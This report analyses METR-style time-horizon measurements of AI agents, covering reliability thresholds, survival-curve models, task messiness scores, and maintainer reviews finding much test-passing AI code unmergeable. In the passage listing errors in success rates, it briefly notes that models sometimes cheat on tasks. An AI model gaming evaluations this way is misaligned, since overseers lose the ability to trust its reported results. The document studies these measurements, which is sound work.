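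On its measurements page, METR calls the 50% and 80% trends very similar. The long record up to 2025 supports this, and the evidence since then is too weak to overturn it, but the 80% horizon may be growing more slowly. A forecast can allow for both possibilities. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours in November 2026, the 80% horizon is eight hours if the ratio between them is 5, and four hours if it is 10. If both horizons double every four months, the 50% horizon would reach a month of human work in eight months and the 80% horizon in about 18 to 22 months. If the 80% horizon starts at four hours and doubles only every 5.4 months, it would take almost two and a half years.

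### An agent's half-life

The logistic curve is a convenient shape with no account of failure behind it. In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve that does have one. Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. If λ is the failure rate per minute, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

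success probability = e^(−λt)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon corresponds to the half-life. It is the t at which e^(−λt) equals 0.5, which is 0.693/λ. The 80% horizon is the t at which e^(−λt) equals 0.8, which is 0.223/λ. The ratio of the two is ln 0.5/ln 0.8, or about 3.1, for every agent, because λ cancels. For example, an agent that completes each of three equal stretches of work 80% of the time completes all three 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of the time, or about 51%.

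Ord suggested that the gap arises because a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. The chance of success would then fall exponentially with the task's length, however the task is divided. If horizons also double at a steady rate, each higher reliability requirement adds a fixed delay. Under this model, the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon, so the 80% horizon is 1.6 doublings behind. The 99% horizon would be 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about six doublings behind, which is two years if horizons double every four months.

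Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 3.9 was close enough to 3.1 that Ord attributed the difference to noise. But the original paper's range of 4 to 6 is above 3.1, and so are all the ratios in the table and all the corrected ratios for Opus 4.6. A half-life of 12 hours would give Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but even the most favourable of Barry's fits puts it much lower.

The constant failure rate fits people even worse. METR's human baseliners succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would succeed less than 1% of the time on tasks of around 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

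Gus Hamilton then fitted a more general survival curve, the Weibull, to METR's data:

success probability = e^(−(λt)^K)

When K is 1, this is Ord's model. When K is below 1, the failure rate per minute is lower for longer tasks, and the ratio of the two horizons becomes 3.1^(1/K). Hamilton found K below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, which makes the ratio 6.6. For people, K was about 0.4. If an agent and a person had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on much longer tasks and worse on very short ones. Ord accepted that the failure rate isn't constant.

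A K below 1 could mean that agents make fewer fatal mistakes once they are well into a task and have understood it, but it could also come from averaging over tasks with different failure rates. Suppose that each task has a constant failure rate, but some tasks are much riskier per hour than others. Averaging a steep exponential with a gentle one gives a curve that drops quickly at first and then levels off, because nearly all the successes at long lengths come from the less risky tasks. The average would have a K below 1 even if no agent became less likely to fail as it went on. METR's curves average over a very mixed set of tasks, and results from repeated attempts suggest that this mixture explains a good deal of the low K.

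### Same task, same result

METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only 3% of the time.

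GPT-5 isn't unusual in this. Across 26 models and the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. If runs were independent and the fitted success rates correct, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets, a figure that is high because many of the tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. A success rate of 50% or 80% thus describes a population of tasks more than the agent's luck on any one of them.

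This limits what retrying can do. An agent with three attempts at every task, and a perfect way of telling which attempt worked, would complete 87.5% of the tasks if each attempt had a 50% chance of success. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50% chance per attempt on the mixed tasks, it would complete 62.5%, and further attempts could not raise that above two thirds. Checking and retrying raise reliability mainly on tasks where the agent already succeeds some of the time. Tasks it always fails need a better model, a different scaffold or a person.

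The pattern also counts against the simplest version of Ord's explanation. Random slips in a long chain of steps would happen at different places on different runs, and some runs would avoid them. An agent that fails the same task six times in a row seems more likely to lack a skill the task requires, or to misread the instructions the same way each time.

A team that runs the same kind of routine job every week soon learns whether the agent can do it. The team can then hand over the jobs the agent always completes and get far better than 80% reliability on them. Research offers fewer chances to learn this. If a project has no close precedent, the team can't know beforehand which third it belongs to. Running the agent once or twice more helps only if someone can tell a good result from a bad one.

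### Why 99 percent horizons are out of reach

Kwa and colleagues said that their dataset was too small to measure horizons confidently even at a 95% success rate. For 99%, METR estimated in its January note that a suite would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. The current suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. That many are needed because an agent that succeeds 99% of the time will fail only about three tasks in 300. With 30 tasks, it would most likely fail none, and so would an agent with a 99.9% success rate.

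More attempts at the existing tasks would not make up for the shortage of tasks, because most repeated runs agree and a seventh or eighth adds almost no information. The tasks also have to be varied enough to include the unusual jobs on which the agent would fail in real use, or the measurement will miss the failures it is meant to detect.

Mistakes in the tasks are just as serious an obstacle. If 2% of a suite's tasks have a wrong answer key, a broken test or an unfair instruction, no agent can score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon comes out as zero. The same flaws would hardly affect a 50% horizon, but measuring a 99% horizon would require an error rate far below 1%. It would also require very short tasks, which METR notes are harder to design and to time people on.

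Fitted curves don't give a reliable 99% horizon. For Opus 4.6, METR's logistic formula gives 12 hours divided by 99^(1/β), which is about 19 seconds. The Weibull curve that Barry fitted to the same data implies about 8 seconds, and Ord's half-life model a little over 10 minutes. The half-life model fits worst, but the other two predicted held-out results about equally well in Barry's tests. Those two nearly agree on the 80% horizon, yet they differ by more than a factor of two at 99%. Neither the 19-second nor the 8-second figure is a believable estimate of what the model can reliably do, because both mostly reflect how the formulas treat a handful of failures on trivial tasks.

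METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons do. That may be true, but both of those horizons are calculated from the same two fitted numbers, so their agreement is not independent support. Going from 80% to 99% is also a large extrapolation.

How much this matters depends on how easily the work can be checked. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a ten-hour task, spends an hour checking the result, and redoes the task whenever it is wrong. On average this takes the researcher six hours per task at a 50% success rate and three at 80%, so the agent saves time even at 50%. If the only way to check the result is to do the work again, the saving disappears, and the researcher has to either trust the agent or not use it. METR's January note says that some tasks of this kind, where mistakes are serious and hard to detect, would need a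 success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

Machine learning research has many steps that need high reliability, such as cleaning a dataset that months of experiments will depend on, writing the scoring code behind every later comparison, and setting up a training run too expensive to repeat. An error in any of these may go unnoticed because the resulting number looks plausible. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of steps. If a project has 20 such steps, each of which must be right, and failures are independent, an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the project without an error about 1% of the time. At 98% per step, it does so 67% of the time, and at 99%, 82%.

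Other parts of the same research tolerate frequent failure. A 10% success rate would be ample for making a training program run faster, because a researcher can launch fifty attempts, time them all, and keep the fastest one that still gives the right output.

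## Messy tasks and their measured effect on success

Two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, and to some extent the same tasks are hard for every model. Kwa and colleagues calculated how far each model's success rate on each task was above or below the rate that the task's length predicts. These deviations had a correlation of 0.38 between models, compared with 0.71 for the success rates themselves.

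Some of that agreement may come from mistakes in the human times, but METR's staff also suspected a real cause. They noticed in transcripts of failed runs that agents struggled in "messier" settings, where feedback was unclear or the agent had to look for information. They turned this impression into a messiness score.

### The sixteen properties

METR scores a task's messiness by giving it one point for each of 16 yes-or-no properties that applies. It expected these properties to make real work harder than benchmark tasks and to affect how well agents do. METR doesn't group them, but they fall fairly naturally into five kinds.

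Four properties concern goals and scoring. A task gets a point if it comes from a real problem or represents a complete piece of real work, and nobody has deliberately made it easier. It gets another if a program alone can't score it. It gets a third if the instructions leave out a scoring detail that affects what the agent should do. For example, a task earns this third point if it rewards both speed and accuracy without giving their weights. Asking how many days there were in March 2022 doesn't earn it, however little the instructions say about scoring, because there is only one sensible way to answer.

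METR calls the remaining property in this group "implicit generalizability". A task has it when an agent could meet every stated condition and still produce something useless, and the scoring checks for this. In METR's example, an agent is told to train a good small language model that reaches a target accuracy. A model that took a minute to generate each token might reach the target but be too slow to use.

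Three properties concern feedback and information. The agent may be unable to check its answer during the run without considerable extra work. It may need facts it could not have known beforehand, such as how an unfamiliar system behaves. Or it may be unable to tell whether its own actions caused an effect, which METR calls "difficult counterfactuals". For example, an agent might be speeding up a computer network that has occasional cascading failures its instructions don't mention. If the network fails soon after the agent changes something, the cause could be the change, a rise in traffic or chance. Machine learning researchers have the same difficulty when a new training method beats an old one by a margin that a different random seed could have produced.

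Three more properties concern scarce resources and mistakes. The first is that the task depends on something the agent can use up and not replace, such as a fixed number of queries to a program that checks answers. The usual limits on time and money don't count. The second is that the agent can't easily return to its starting point, even if it avoids obvious blunders such as deleting everything. The third, irreversible mistakes, has the most exact definition on the list. METR considers a professional at the 20th percentile of people who know the field but not the task. The task gets the point if this person would have more than a 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of the work that permanently lowers the best score they could reach.

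Three properties concern changing environments and other agents. The environment may change in important ways even if the agent does nothing, an opponent may exploit the agent's weaknesses, or the agent may have to coordinate with others in real time or manage several processes at once. A task that requires several training runs in parallel counts as coordination, but watching a single run doesn't.

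The last three points concern novelty and changes to the agent itself. A task counts as novel if an unusual constraint causes much of its difficulty. A task earns the second point if the agent must modify part of itself, which includes building a new tool or creating training data, and the third if the agent must improve itself across a wide range of tasks. A task that requires creating training data to make the agent better at one narrow job earns the point for self-modification but not the one for self-improvement.

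These properties overlap, so a single feature of a task can add several points. Limiting an agent to three guesses at an answer adds three points, because the guesses are a limited resource, the agent can't take one back, and a careless early guess does permanent damage. Not specifying what counts as a good answer may add only one or two.

### The same problem in two versions

The RE-Bench task Scaling Law Experiment shows how the score works on machine learning research. The agent has to find the best trade-off between a language model's hidden size (the width of its internal layers) and its number of training steps, for a training run of 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. It may only carry out runs of less than 10¹⁶ operations, a fiftieth of that, so it must extrapolate from small runs. The agent's score combines the loss (prediction error) that its chosen settings achieve in the full-size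 run with the error in its forecast of that loss.

AI companies face a messier version of much the same question. Suppose a research team has a fixed amount of computing power for experiments and must recommend the size and training length of the company's next large model, which the company can afford to train only once. The table rates both versions using METR's definitions. The ratings are illustrative and not METR's own.

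| Property | RE-Bench task | Open project |
|---|---|---|
| Real-life source, not simplified | no | yes |
| Scoring not purely automatic | no | yes |
| Scoring not fully described | no | yes |
| Must be useful beyond the stated conditions | no | yes |
| No way provided to check the answer | yes | yes |
| Must seek out information | yes | yes |
| Hard to tell what caused an effect | arguable | yes |
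| Limited resource | no | yes |
| Hard to reset | no | yes |
| Irreversible mistakes likely | no | yes |
| Environment changes by itself | no | arguable |
| Opponents exploit weaknesses | no | no |
| Real-time coordination | arguable | yes |
| Novel situation | yes | arguable |
| Self-modification | no | no |
| Self-improvement | no | no |
| **Messiness score** | **3 to 5** | **11 to 13** |

The technical question is nearly the same in both versions. The open project differs mostly in that its goal is less certain and its mistakes have worse consequences. Nobody has told the team how to weigh the quality of the finished model against the cost of running it, and if the first batch of experiments is badly designed, the team can't recover the computing time those experiments used.

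### What a point of messiness costs

Two contractors and one METR researcher rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that a task like writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

They then tested whether messiness helps to explain the successes and failures that length does not. For each HCAST task, they subtracted the success rate that its length predicts from the rate they observed, and fitted a straight line to the result:

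excess success rate = constant − 0.081 × messiness score

Each additional messiness point was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. For two tasks that take people equally long, the fitted line predicts a success rate about 40 points lower on a task scoring 6 than on one scoring 1. The R² was 0.25, so messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that remained after allowing for length. Errors in the human times, properties missing from the list and chance would all contribute to the rest.

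This line can't be applied literally to research. A paper that scores 12, the middle of METR's range, is 8.8 points above the average task, which implies a fall of 71 percentage points (8.8 × 8.1). An agent that succeeds at half of METR's average tasks of some length would then have a success rate of minus 21% on research of the same length. Kwa and colleagues offered the line only as a rough way to convey the size of the effect. They also define excess success inconsistently, in one place as a plain difference and in another as a fraction of the predicted rate. If the 8.1% is a fraction, the same calculation lowers a 50% success rate to about 14%.

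A logistic curve avoids negative success rates. Around 50%, a fall of 8.1 points corresponds to a drop of about 0.32 in the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A drop 8.8 times as large in the log odds would take the success rate from 50% to about 5%.

The same shift also implies a shorter time horizon. With a slope β between 0.77 and 1, typical of the models in the study, the horizon on research would be 17 to 41 times shorter than on METR's average task, or about 4.1 to 5.4 doublings. If horizons double every four months, research would be 16 to 21 months behind. A 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to a horizon of roughly 1 to 2.5 hours on writing a paper.

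These figures are more plausible than the 71 points, but they depend on the same extrapolation, and research would score its extra messiness points largely for properties that METR could not test. Some properties, such as human scoring and other autonomous agents, are absent from every task in the suite, so the data cannot show their effect. The 8.1 points are an average drop in success for the kinds of messiness in METR's tasks, and an unclear goal might reduce an agent's success by much more than that, or by less.

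Adding up the points also assumes that each property lowers success by the same amount, regardless of which others are present. That seems doubtful for research. An agent can sometimes clarify a vague goal from its user's reaction to a first attempt, or make up for missing feedback by building its own test from a precise goal. An agent with neither a precise goal nor any feedback has much less information to work with. If properties compound like this, a line fitted to fairly tidy tasks will understate the difficulty of very messy ones.

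### Growth on messier and cleaner tasks

Slower improvement on messy tasks would matter more for forecasts than a lower success rate. Kwa and colleagues checked for slower improvement by dividing the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half and comparing how success rates had changed in each.

On tasks under an hour, AI agents' success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy half. The messier half had lower success rates throughout, but Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau or of much slower progress there. On longer tasks, improvement was also not obviously slower in the messier half.

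This is the best direct evidence that the trend in horizons might carry over to messier work, but it is weaker than the two matching figures suggest, because equal rises in success rate need not mean equal growth in time horizon. On a logistic curve with β equal to 1, a rise from 20% to 60% takes about 2.6 doublings of the horizon, as does a rise from 40% to 80%. A rise from 55% to 95% takes about four, because each doubling adds less to the success rate near the top of the curve. If models were close to the ceiling on the short, clean tasks by 2025, their horizons on those tasks could have grown considerably faster than on the messy ones, even though success rates rose by similar amounts.

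Kwa and colleagues found that messiness increases with task length and that the suite has hardly any short tasks with high messiness scores. The messier half of the tasks under an hour must therefore be mostly mildly messy. Even the messiest task in the suite scores below METR's range for a research paper. Comparing the two halves shows that a few points of messiness did not visibly slow progress, but not whether ten or twelve points would.

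The comparison also ends in May 2025. If reinforcement learning has helped most on clean tasks since then, a gap in growth rate between clean and messy tasks could have opened.

### Weaknesses of the score

Three raters are few for judgements as fine as whether a weak professional would have a 20% chance of making an irreversible mistake. Kwa and colleagues don't report how often the three agreed. For a different exercise, in which people scored proposed changes to METR's code, they report a correlation of only 50 to 60% between contractors' scores. Random errors in the messiness ratings would flatten the fitted line, so the true drop in success per point of messiness could be larger than 8.1.

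However, METR's staff picked properties that they thought would trouble the models of the day, after seeing where those models failed. Kwa and colleagues warn that this makes the list "somewhat adversarially selected" and probably exaggerates the effect of messiness. They also expect corrections based on the score to work less well for models released long before or after the study. For example, an agent from 2023 might repeat a failed command until its budget ran out, but newer models have mostly lost this weakness. A list written in 2026 might leave out some of the 16 properties and add others.

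Messier tasks also tend to be longer, and the regression can separate the two effects only if the recorded lengths are right. Those lengths leave out failed human attempts, so if people fail more often on messy tasks, agents will do worse on those tasks than the recorded lengths predict, and the regression will attribute the whole shortfall to messiness. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, so a prediction that assumes difficulty grows steadily with length will be wrong for some lengths. Because the messiness score rises with length, it can pick up part of that error.

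A more basic problem with holding length constant is that messiness also slows people down, and METR measures a task's length by how long people take. If unclear instructions turn a one-hour job into a two-hour job, METR records a two-hour task, and the agent's expected success rate falls accordingly. The 8.1-point reduction in success therefore excludes any effect of messiness that is already reflected in the longer human time. If a research project takes three months because its goal keeps changing, its measured length already includes some of the effect of its messiness.

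### A task with scrambled file names

METR made one attempt to add mess directly to an existing task, which avoids comparing different tasks. The original task gives the agent nested folders of papers and asks a question about one paper, such as how many tasks the best agent in the "AR report" completed. For the messier version, METR replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files uninformative names like "final" and "my_file", and told the agent only that the answer was somewhere in the folders.

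People took 53 minutes on the messier version of the task, compared with 24 on the original, but OpenAI's o1 did better on it, succeeding 50% of the time instead of 34%. Judging by the transcripts, the report's name in the original question seems to have hurt o1. It often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document used the name "ARA report", and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked through the files more broadly and found the right one more often.

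Kwa and colleagues report about a hundred runs across the two versions. If each version had 50 runs, a gap of up to 19 points could be chance, so o1's improvement may not be real. But on METR's curve, with a slope near 1, the increase in task length from 24 to 53 minutes would by itself have reduced o1's success rate from 34% to about 20%. Its 50% result is well outside the margin of error for that prediction.

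The test involves a single task and a single model, and scrambled names may not change the messiness score, since none of the 16 properties covers how well files are organized. It does show that mess can affect people and agents for different reasons. The people lost time because they had been using the file names to find their way around. The cleaner version contained a helpful but slightly wrong detail, which o1 relied on too much. Research is full of similar errors, such as misreported hyperparameters and outdated dataset descriptions, and a list of properties like METR's would not catch them.

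### A null result on newer models

In 2026 a researcher with access to METR's task data tried to find out which properties make tasks unexpectedly easy or hard for more recent models. The researcher put GPT-5.4 inside each HCAST and RE-Bench task, with the same tools an agent would have, and asked it to rate the task on about 25 properties, nearly all of them yes-or-no. Some resembled METR's, such as whether the agent can check its score with little effort, whether mistakes are reversible and whether luck can decide the result. Others were new, including how similar the task is to the models' likely training problems and whether familiar methods are enough to solve it.

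The researcher used four models, two from Anthropic (Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex), and calculated how far each model's success rate on each task was from the rate predicted from its time horizon, then averaged the four differences. None of the three properties the researcher had named in advance as most promising showed a clear effect, and the estimate for one was in the opposite direction to the one expected. Two of the three combined several simpler properties, such as whether an agent can both check its progress with little effort and manage without new ideas. Across the wider set of properties, only one had a significant effect in the expected direction. Models did slightly better on tasks they could solve by combining known approaches, and even this effect was barely significant on one of three statistical measures.

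The researcher still believes that agents are much stronger on some kinds of work than on others, and gave several reasons why the analysis might have missed it:

- METR's suite is narrow. All its tasks are software problems with automatic scores, so the properties vary less than they do in real work.
- The ratings may be poor. Some definitions were vague, the researcher checked only a limited sample, and a yes or no hides differences of degree.
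- The success rates contain errors of their own. Models that cheat get a zero even on tasks they could have solved honestly, some tasks depend on websites that have since changed, and the human times are imperfect.
- Several properties may matter at once and tend to occur together, which makes the effect of each hard to isolate.

The suite's narrowness is probably the most important of these limitations, and it matters more for newer models. Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, so it should pass nearly all of METR's shorter tasks, however messy they are. Any effect of messiness would therefore show up mainly in the longest tasks, which are few and have the least certain human completion times.

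The null result doesn't refute the original regression. METR added its 16 ratings into one score, which can reveal an effect too small to detect in any single property, and it studied older models, which failed more often. Both results could be correct if newer models have overcome the difficulties on METR's list, or if the effect of messiness was always smaller than 8.1 points and the choice of properties inflated the estimate. Either way, the 8.1-point figure is a poor guide to how much messiness lowers agents' success rates today, and any research time horizon derived from it is unreliable too.

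The researcher's best guess was that success depends most on how similar a task is to the models' training data and whether an agent can improve its solution in small, measurable steps. If so, agents would do worst on problems that need a new approach. Few of METR's tasks test this, and the analysis found only weak evidence for it.

METR's index of its informal research papers, *Notes*, lists none devoted to messiness up to 16 November 2026. The tests of judgement in that month's update involve work that matters for automating AI research, as Newsroom America reported. Testing such work directly avoids extrapolating from tidier tasks, but requires a way to score answers that a program can't mark.

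## Unclear goals and work that passes its tests but cannot be used

A goal is unclear when some of its conditions for success are unstated. Most requests leave some out, and a program can check only the conditions that somebody has written into it. METR's messiness definitions give the example of a request for a good small language model that sets a target for accuracy but doesn't mention speed, because anyone would take speed for granted.

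A hard goal can still be clear. If the request had specified the accuracy, the speed and the phone the model must run on, perhaps nobody could have met it, but anyone could have checked whether a given model did. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task of this kind from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. The task is to replace part of a graph library with code that runs at least 5,000 times faster, and the instructions list what the hidden checker will examine.

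An agent is missing context when it lacks facts that a colleague could supply without deciding anything new about the goal. For example, it may know that the model has to be fast on a particular phone but not which chip the phone contains. Missing context and unclear goals often occur together, since much of what an insider knows is what colleagues will accept.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In some of them, hidden tests check for requirements that the instructions omit and that nobody could reasonably infer. An agent's failure on such a task is not evidence that it handles unclear goals badly. The useful tasks for measuring that ability are those where a competent person would work out the missing requirement from the request and its context.

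### The same work scored twice

To find out how much automatic scoring misses, METR had people review code that a program had already scored. In the first comparison, reported in METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed one run from each of 15 issues and judged whether the people who maintain the project could merge the code (accept it into the project) without substantial extra work. None of the 15 runs met this standard, including the four that had passed the tests.

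| Fault | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or substandard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of these faults. One submission that passed its tests added a function that cuts up text without splitting emoji or accented characters. It worked as well as the human version, but it duplicated checks the project didn't need and ignored an existing function that did part of the job. It also lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix it in 15 minutes.

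The four passing submissions would have taken an estimated 26 minutes to repair on average, a third of the average time the original developers took. So a submission judged "not mergeable" can still be mostly finished. Four is also a very small sample. Even if half of all passing submissions were usable, four out of four would fail review about 6% of the time.

The second, much larger comparison is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 issues. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, and the maintainers worked on three of its projects: scikit-learn (a machine learning library), Sphinx and pytest. Five models wrote the solutions, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025).

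The maintainers saw only solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the rest as failures. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each solution. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models because the agents had not been told to write any.

Maintainers also reject some code written by people, so METR mixed in 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which gives a model with 34% of its solutions accepted an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the automatic scores were still 24 percentage points higher on average than the adjusted acceptance rates, and about half of the passing solutions would not have been merged. Some rejections were for style, but others were for code that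 broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem.

The human control had only 47 solutions, so its true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81%, which would put that example model's adjusted score between 42 and 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The reviewers may also have recognized human solutions that their own projects had used for years, which would have raised the human rate. Neither problem is big enough to remove a 24-point gap.

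### From rejected work to a shorter horizon

METR also calculated time horizons from both sets of scores, using the benchmark's own estimates of how long each issue takes a person.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min | 9 |
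| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min | 6 |

METR puts the ratio for Sonnet 4.5 at about 7, presumably from unrounded figures. That is about 2.8 doublings, which would take about 11 months if horizons double every four months.

The ratios vary so much partly because a 50% horizon reacts violently to a high rejection rate. Suppose that people can use a share *a* of the solutions that pass, whatever the length of the task. The rate of usable work is then *a* times the pass rate, and setting this to one half gives

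usable horizon = h × (2a − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the ordinary 50% horizon and β the slope of the curve. With β equal to 1, rejecting 20% of passing solutions makes the horizon 1.7 times shorter, and rejecting 40% makes it five times shorter. If reviewers reject half, the horizon falls to zero, because even an agent that passed every test would produce usable work only half the time. A horizon of 8 minutes can exist only if reviewers are more lenient on very short tasks, and SWE-bench has little data there. METR warns that it had to extrapolate.

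The horizon calculation also appears to use the maintainers' raw decisions, without the adjustment for human solutions. If so, some of the sevenfold difference comes from strictness that human contributors would also face. The direction of the effect is certain, but a factor of seven is a poor estimate for other work.

### Tests built around mergeability

All five models in the maintainer study are now more than a year old. The best evidence on newer models comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects turned their own standards into grading criteria. Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others check that the agent's new tests fail on the old, broken code, or that the agent changed only the files it needed to. A language model judges readability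 and design against written criteria. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion, meaning one over which the maintainer would reject the change.

In one task, the agent must send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same for now, so an ordinary test of the program's behaviour would pass. But if someone later changes where warnings go, the first line will go to the new place and the rest to the old one. The maintainer had made avoiding this a blocking criterion.

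Opus 4.8, the best model at the June 2026 launch, scored 34.3% on the hundred hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest fifty. Version 2.0, from October, has larger tasks and puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting conditions the agent should infer. For example, if a user reports a bug and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 led at version 2.0's launch with 45.5%, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2 in November.

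The 49.1% is an average score, with marks deducted for lesser faults, so at least that share of solutions must have met every blocking criterion. Cognition gives no human score, so it is hard to say how far this falls short of a person. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the one the project merged, often because reviewers had found subtle errors in the original, so real maintainers have accepted code that might fail this benchmark. There are also no human completion times, so nobody can convert the scores into a time horizon.

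Models with similar scores on version 1.1 were further apart on the new version. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%, while Opus 5.5 lost only nine points from 54.6%. Larger tasks may explain some of this, but models that score similarly on one set of coding tasks can evidently differ a good deal on another whose instructions specify less.

Open-source projects are also unusually well documented. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) instead uses private code licensed from companies. The code has unwritten conventions, and the tasks include jobs such as correcting billing or calculating taxes. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate, 38.8%. There were only ten tasks, so the figure could easily be quite different on another ten. But a research lab's code probably resembles these companies' code more than scikit-learn's.

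### What an insider already knows

METR tested the effect of context more directly in an experiment on its own repository, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. One issue was little more than a remark that a resampling step "does not reweight runs". A maintainer resolved it in 20 minutes. A contractor spent 113 minutes and submitted work that still needed changes, and none of the three models tested made any progress in five attempts each.

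Kwa and colleagues found that contractors' times predict agents' success better than maintainers' times do. The table is a test of this finding for o1, using the model's 39-minute horizon and assuming a slope of 1. The last column shows the average mark maintainers gave o1's work.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Predicted from maintainer's time | Predicted from contractor's time | o1's mark |
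|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 89% | 33% | 88% |
| Reweighting | 20 min | 113 min | 66% | 26% | 0% |
| Half of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 89% | 36% | 85% |
| Comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 89% | 30% | 0% |
| **Average** | | | **83%** | **31%** | **43%** |

The contractors' times better predict o1's average success rate, but neither set of times predicts its results on individual issues well. o1 nearly always solved two of the four issues and never solved the other two. The claim that agents perform like outsiders is plausible, but there is very little evidence for it.

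A lab needs to convert horizons quoted in contractors' hours before applying them to its own researchers. If those researchers are 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, the 40-hour horizon of November 2026 corresponds to 2.2 to 8 hours of a researcher's work, and the 4 hours 50 minutes that AXRP gives for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to 16 to 58 minutes. If horizons double every four months, agents would reach a month of a contractor's work eight months after November 2026, and a month of a researcher's work 18 to 25 months after November 2026.

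But this conversion assumes that lack of context multiplies the time a task takes, and the four issues fit a fixed addition at least as well. The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers, which looks like a fixed 80 minutes or so for learning an unfamiliar codebase. If the added time were fixed, it would greatly lengthen a five-minute repair, but 40 contractor-hours would be nearly 39 insider-hours, and the conversion would hardly matter for a project of that length.

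The truth for research is probably in between. A month-long project requires more background knowledge than a small repair, such as which earlier runs failed and which version of a dataset is faulty, so the time needed to learn it must grow with the project. Kwa and colleagues note that new hires often need weeks before they contribute anything of value. But an outsider seems unlikely to need five hours or more for every hour of a long project. The 2.2-hour figure in particular is extrapolated from a five-minute chore.

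METR's 2025 comparison also points to a smaller multiplier, at least for well-documented projects. It measured task length by how long the projects' own developers took. If outsiders had needed five times as long, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fitted curve would predict a success rate of about 13% on an issue of average length, but the model passed the tests in 38% of its runs. Public discussions and clear conventions presumably supplied much of the context. The model may also have seen these projects in training, whereas it could not have seen a lab's private code.

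Multiplying the penalty for missing context by the sevenfold penalty for unmergeable work would count some failures twice. Maintainers marked the work in METR's repository as they would review a colleague's, so those results already include rejections for poor quality.

### Whether better instructions would be enough

The agents' work may have fallen short partly because no one had told them what the maintainers wanted. In both comparisons the agents had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompts would likely solve many of the remaining problems, but it did not test this.

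The prompt in the 2025 comparison told the agent to run any formatting and style checks the project had, but three of the four passing submissions still had formatting, style or type errors. Three of the four also had inadequate documentation, which the prompt never mentioned. Stating the requirement didn't obviously help this model, though a real benefit could easily have been missed with only four submissions. METR had spent only a few hours on the prompt and gave no examples of good submissions from the same project.

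FrontierCode gives its agents more help. Each task comes with the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, yet Opus 4.8 still scored 34.3% on the hundred hardest tasks. Lu and colleagues don't report scores without the guidelines, so we can't tell how much they help. But their example of the split warning shows the limits of general advice, because the agent could follow every guideline it had and still miss that particular condition.

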